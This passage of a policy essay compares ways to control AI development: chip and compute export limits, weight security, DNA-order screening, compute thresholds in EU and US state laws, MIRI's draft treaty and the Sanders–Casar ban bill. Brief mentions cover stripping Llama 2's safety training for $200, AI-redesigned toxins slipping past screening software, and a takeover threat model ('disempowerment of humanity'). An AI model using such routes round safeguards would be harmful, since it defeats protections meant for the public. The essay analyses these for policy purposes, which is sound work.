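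China's advantage in electricity will matter more if its chip production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for China, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. At Horinger's rate, those would draw about 42 to 64 gigawatts, though newer chips should need less. China added roughly 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the United States, but much of China's new capacity was solar, which produces nothing at night.

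## Does the best lever change with the aim?

A government may want to stay ahead of a rival state, keep terrorists and criminals from obtaining a dangerous ability, or slow down every developer, including its own. These aims have very different targets. A rival state has money, engineers and years to work around a control. A small group has little of any of these, but it may need only one copy of a model. A government can inspect its own developers and pass laws to restrain them, but foreign developers may carry on.

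Judged by the evidence on each input, the levers suit the three aims roughly as follows:

| Lever | Slowing a rival state | Keeping abilities from small groups | Restraining every developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and chipmaking | High | Low | High |
| Limits on rented compute | High while the rival is short of chips | Low | High |
| Secrecy or limits on research | Medium | Low once a method is public | High for a long halt |
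| Guarding or withholding weights | High | High | Medium |
| Limits on data | Low | High for biology | Low |
| Limits on people | Low | Low | Medium |
| Screening of physical materials | None | High for biology, none for hacking | None |

### Slowing a rival state

Chips and rented compute are the best levers for this aim because they are hard for a large state to replace. China can educate its own engineers, collect its own text and read published papers, but it cannot yet make enough high-bandwidth memory or buy the best lithography machines. Guarding model weights is nearly as important, because someone who steals a finished model gets the benefit of chips their country could not buy.

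None of these controls will stop a determined state for good, so the realistic measure of success is the time gained. If the leader's effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, halving a rival's stock of chips adds about four months to the rival's lag. The lag then stays at its new length. Slowing the growth of the stock has a different effect. Suppose the leader's stock grows 2.6-fold a year and the rival's only twofold, while their methods improve equally fast. The gap then widens by a factor of 1.3 each year, which in time is:

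ln 1.3 ÷ ln 7.8 ≈ 0.13 years

The rival falls another month and a half behind for each year the control lasts. This favours controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which limit growth, but they would take more than two and a half years to produce the same four-month delay.

Nobody has measured how much delay the actual controls have caused. American companies started earlier and spent more, so Chinese models would probably have trailed them for a time anyway.

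The value of a few months' delay depends on how one expects AI to develop. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", using his administration's term for AI in general. If the first country to reach some level of AI gains a lasting advantage, a short delay could decide the outcome. If AI spreads as most technologies have, the delay is mainly useful for specific tasks, such as repairing software before a rival's models can find the same faults. The case for a control is easier to judge if officials say beforehand how they will use the time.

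### Keeping dangerous abilities from small groups

A specialised model can be dangerous without being large. Sastry and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program, which took less than 10^23 operations to train. To account for this, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. But two servers with 16 H100s between them could complete a run of that size in about six months at 40% of their top speed. Renting them would cost about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A threshold low enough to catch such runs would also cover much harmless university research.

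Once a developer has published a capable model, other groups do not need to train their own. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat using one chip and $200. Limits on large clusters do not prevent work on that scale.

The decision to release the weights matters most because it determines which other controls are still available. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can refuse requests, check identities and close accounts. Compute controls help mainly earlier, when governments can use them to identify the few developers that could be first to build such a model.

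The United States cannot control whether Moonshot or Zhipu publishes a model. China could, if it adopts its draft licensing rule for open releases and stops approving them automatically. Washington would then want help from the country its chip controls are meant to slow. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The United States can pursue both policies, but each new chip restriction gives Beijing something to demand in return for its help.

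For biological weapons, governments can also control what an attacker needs outside the computer. They can limit data from new experiments, or have companies that make DNA to order screen their sales. These companies can compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. Screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

AI can also help an attacker evade the screening. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI tools to redesign toxic proteins, and screening software missed many of the corresponding genes. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the genes most likely to produce working toxins. Some suppliers do not screen orders, and a laboratory with its own DNA-making machine does not need a supplier.

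Hacking requires no special material, so governments have no equivalent check. The best substitute is to give defenders more time, which a developer can do by letting software companies use a model before everyone else.

### Compute thresholds in safety law

Laws meant to restrain all large developers usually start with a threshold for training compute. A developer can calculate its compute before a run begins, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the three American states with such laws all chose 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European Union's figure.

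| Law | Threshold | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
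| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit |

A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can try to show that it does not, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that poses such a risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

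The American laws focus on catastrophes. New York's law covers risks such as a model contributing to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law, the first of the three, has been in force since January 2026 (AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*).

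Illinois went further in July 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later. Auditors must have no financial interest in the developer. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find when using their models internally, so keeping a model off the market does not exempt it. The compute count includes later training as well as the original run, so a small company that retrains someone else's very large open-weight model could become a "frontier developer", though without the duties that depend on revenue.

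The fines in Illinois are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The law relies more on publicity and auditors than on fines.

None of these laws bans a training run because of its size. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest American bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practice had passed. California's governor vetoed one of the strict bills, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics warned that the bill's fixed threshold would come to cover routine models while missing smaller, dangerous ones. The revenue test in the newer laws does not help cover those smaller models, but it does deal with the complaint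 about routine ones, because few AI developers earn $500 million even if many eventually train models above 10^26 FLOP.

### A draft treaty to halt development

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, proposed a treaty that would go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body.

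The draft limits training compute first:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring, using only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the permitted maximum compute, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum. The technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

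To enforce these limits, governments would control the hardware. Within 120 days they would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. They would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of its top speed would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Separate machines would count as one cluster if they worked on the same job or had fast enough connections, so an owner could not escape the rule by splitting them between buildings.

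American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site, check the code for each monitored run and approve the run in writing. At other times, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared work to confirm the results. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than answering users does. Scher and colleagues compare this monitoring with that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras to watch nuclear sites.

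Finding an undeclared site would depend on intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum. A country that suspected cheating could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the Executive Council consented. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Blocking one would arouse suspicion, but the other country still would not know what was in the building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

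The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make the limits on compute ineffective. If training efficiency tripled every year for three years, the hidden cluster would need about ten weeks instead of five years to match a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues worry about a sudden advance like the transformer and new kinds of AI that need few chips.

Scher and colleagues would ban research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000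 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a few people working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

The draft assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. That assumption is now weaker, because a year later Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Scher and colleagues say that once models can do such work, a treaty must control how people run them as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. The 16 H100s that the draft permits have enough memory to run Kimi K2, and the draft accepts that nobody can recall published weights. It limits further training of published models, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less training than the limit allows.

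Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes that chips report their use to an international agency, which could lower the compute limit as methods improve. This approach would interfere less with research, but it would cover more developers each time the limit fell.

The MIRI draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, close to the lag Epoch AI measured. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. These estimates explain why the draft insists on a global agreement, and why a government that doubts its rivals would join has little reason to go first.

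### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to act first. Their bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity" (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to release a model. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

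The Sanders–Casar bill defines what it bans by ability instead of compute. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to use ability, but they chose compute because nobody can be sure of a model's abilities before training it. Under the bill, a developer might discover only after training that it had built something illegal.

To leave a margin, the bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research, so Reason persuasively concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill also forbids possession, so someone who had only downloaded an open-weight model with one of the traits could be breaking the law. The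 criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations.

Other critics share much of the sponsors' view of the problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports an AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors and asked for "a more measured approach".

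Casar responds to people who want an international deal first by saying that no other industry gets to set limits according to its own tolerance for risk. The bill also tells the government to seek agreements abroad and to use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Several employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have said they would support slowing down if others did too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

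Cappelletti thinks the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, and Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. In November Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones, and hoped that some Republicans might support it. That bill would still need a workable definition of recursive self-improvement. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a doubling is too much and who would measure the rate of improvement.

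### What control costs, and who pays

Broader controls give more power to whoever operates them. Sastry and colleagues warn that officials could use central control of compute to suppress dissent, and that large companies could influence the rules to disadvantage smaller competitors. A remote off switch built into chips would also be a target for hackers. The MIRI draft gives two governments, one of them a one-party state, a veto over much of the world's AI. MIRI replies that without a treaty, control of superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. For someone who expects neither, the treaty concentrates power to prevent an outcome that may never occur.

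Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards that apply to less drastic controls as well. They say governments should use compute controls only for risks they have to prevent in advance, review the list of controlled technology periodically, and set legal limits on what officials may do. Such procedures are easier to enforce within one country than between two rival powers.

Monitoring compute can expose personal data and trade secrets. If a government collects details of every large training run, its records also become an attractive target for spies. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt small-scale computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022, so rules on them need not affect ordinary computers. They also suggest technology that would let a regulator check whether a run complied with the law without learning anything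 else about it, although such tools need more research.

How much this reassures people depends on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's top speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so the state laws affect only large companies. The MIRI draft starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $14,000. Many university laboratories could afford that and would have to show inspectors their code and data. Controls aimed at small groups can also intrude on individuals, because a company that screens DNA orders or checks a model's users has to know who is placing the orders or using the model.

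A country strains its alliances most when it tries to slow a rival, because it needs factories and data centres in other countries to turn away paying customers. It could offer those countries something in exchange. *Keep the Future Human* proposes giving members technical help with their AI systems while restricting exports to countries that stay out. The MIRI draft would let members keep using AI chips under supervision.

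Taiwan poses a special problem for any treaty because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

Limits on speech and movement come mainly from controls on research and people. The MIRI draft would forbid publishing, teaching or funding prohibited research. An American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A ban on AI research would raise the same question, and many more people work in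 AI than ever worked on hydrogen bombs.

Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but say theirs would be narrow. A narrow restriction is more plausible for training methods than for chips, because the main chip companies employ about a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial. For researchers who lose their work, the model in the draft is a programme, begun in 1994, that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Paying people to change fields restricts them much less than an exit ban, but it would cost far more for AI researchers than for those scientists, because some AI researchers earn millions of dollars a year.
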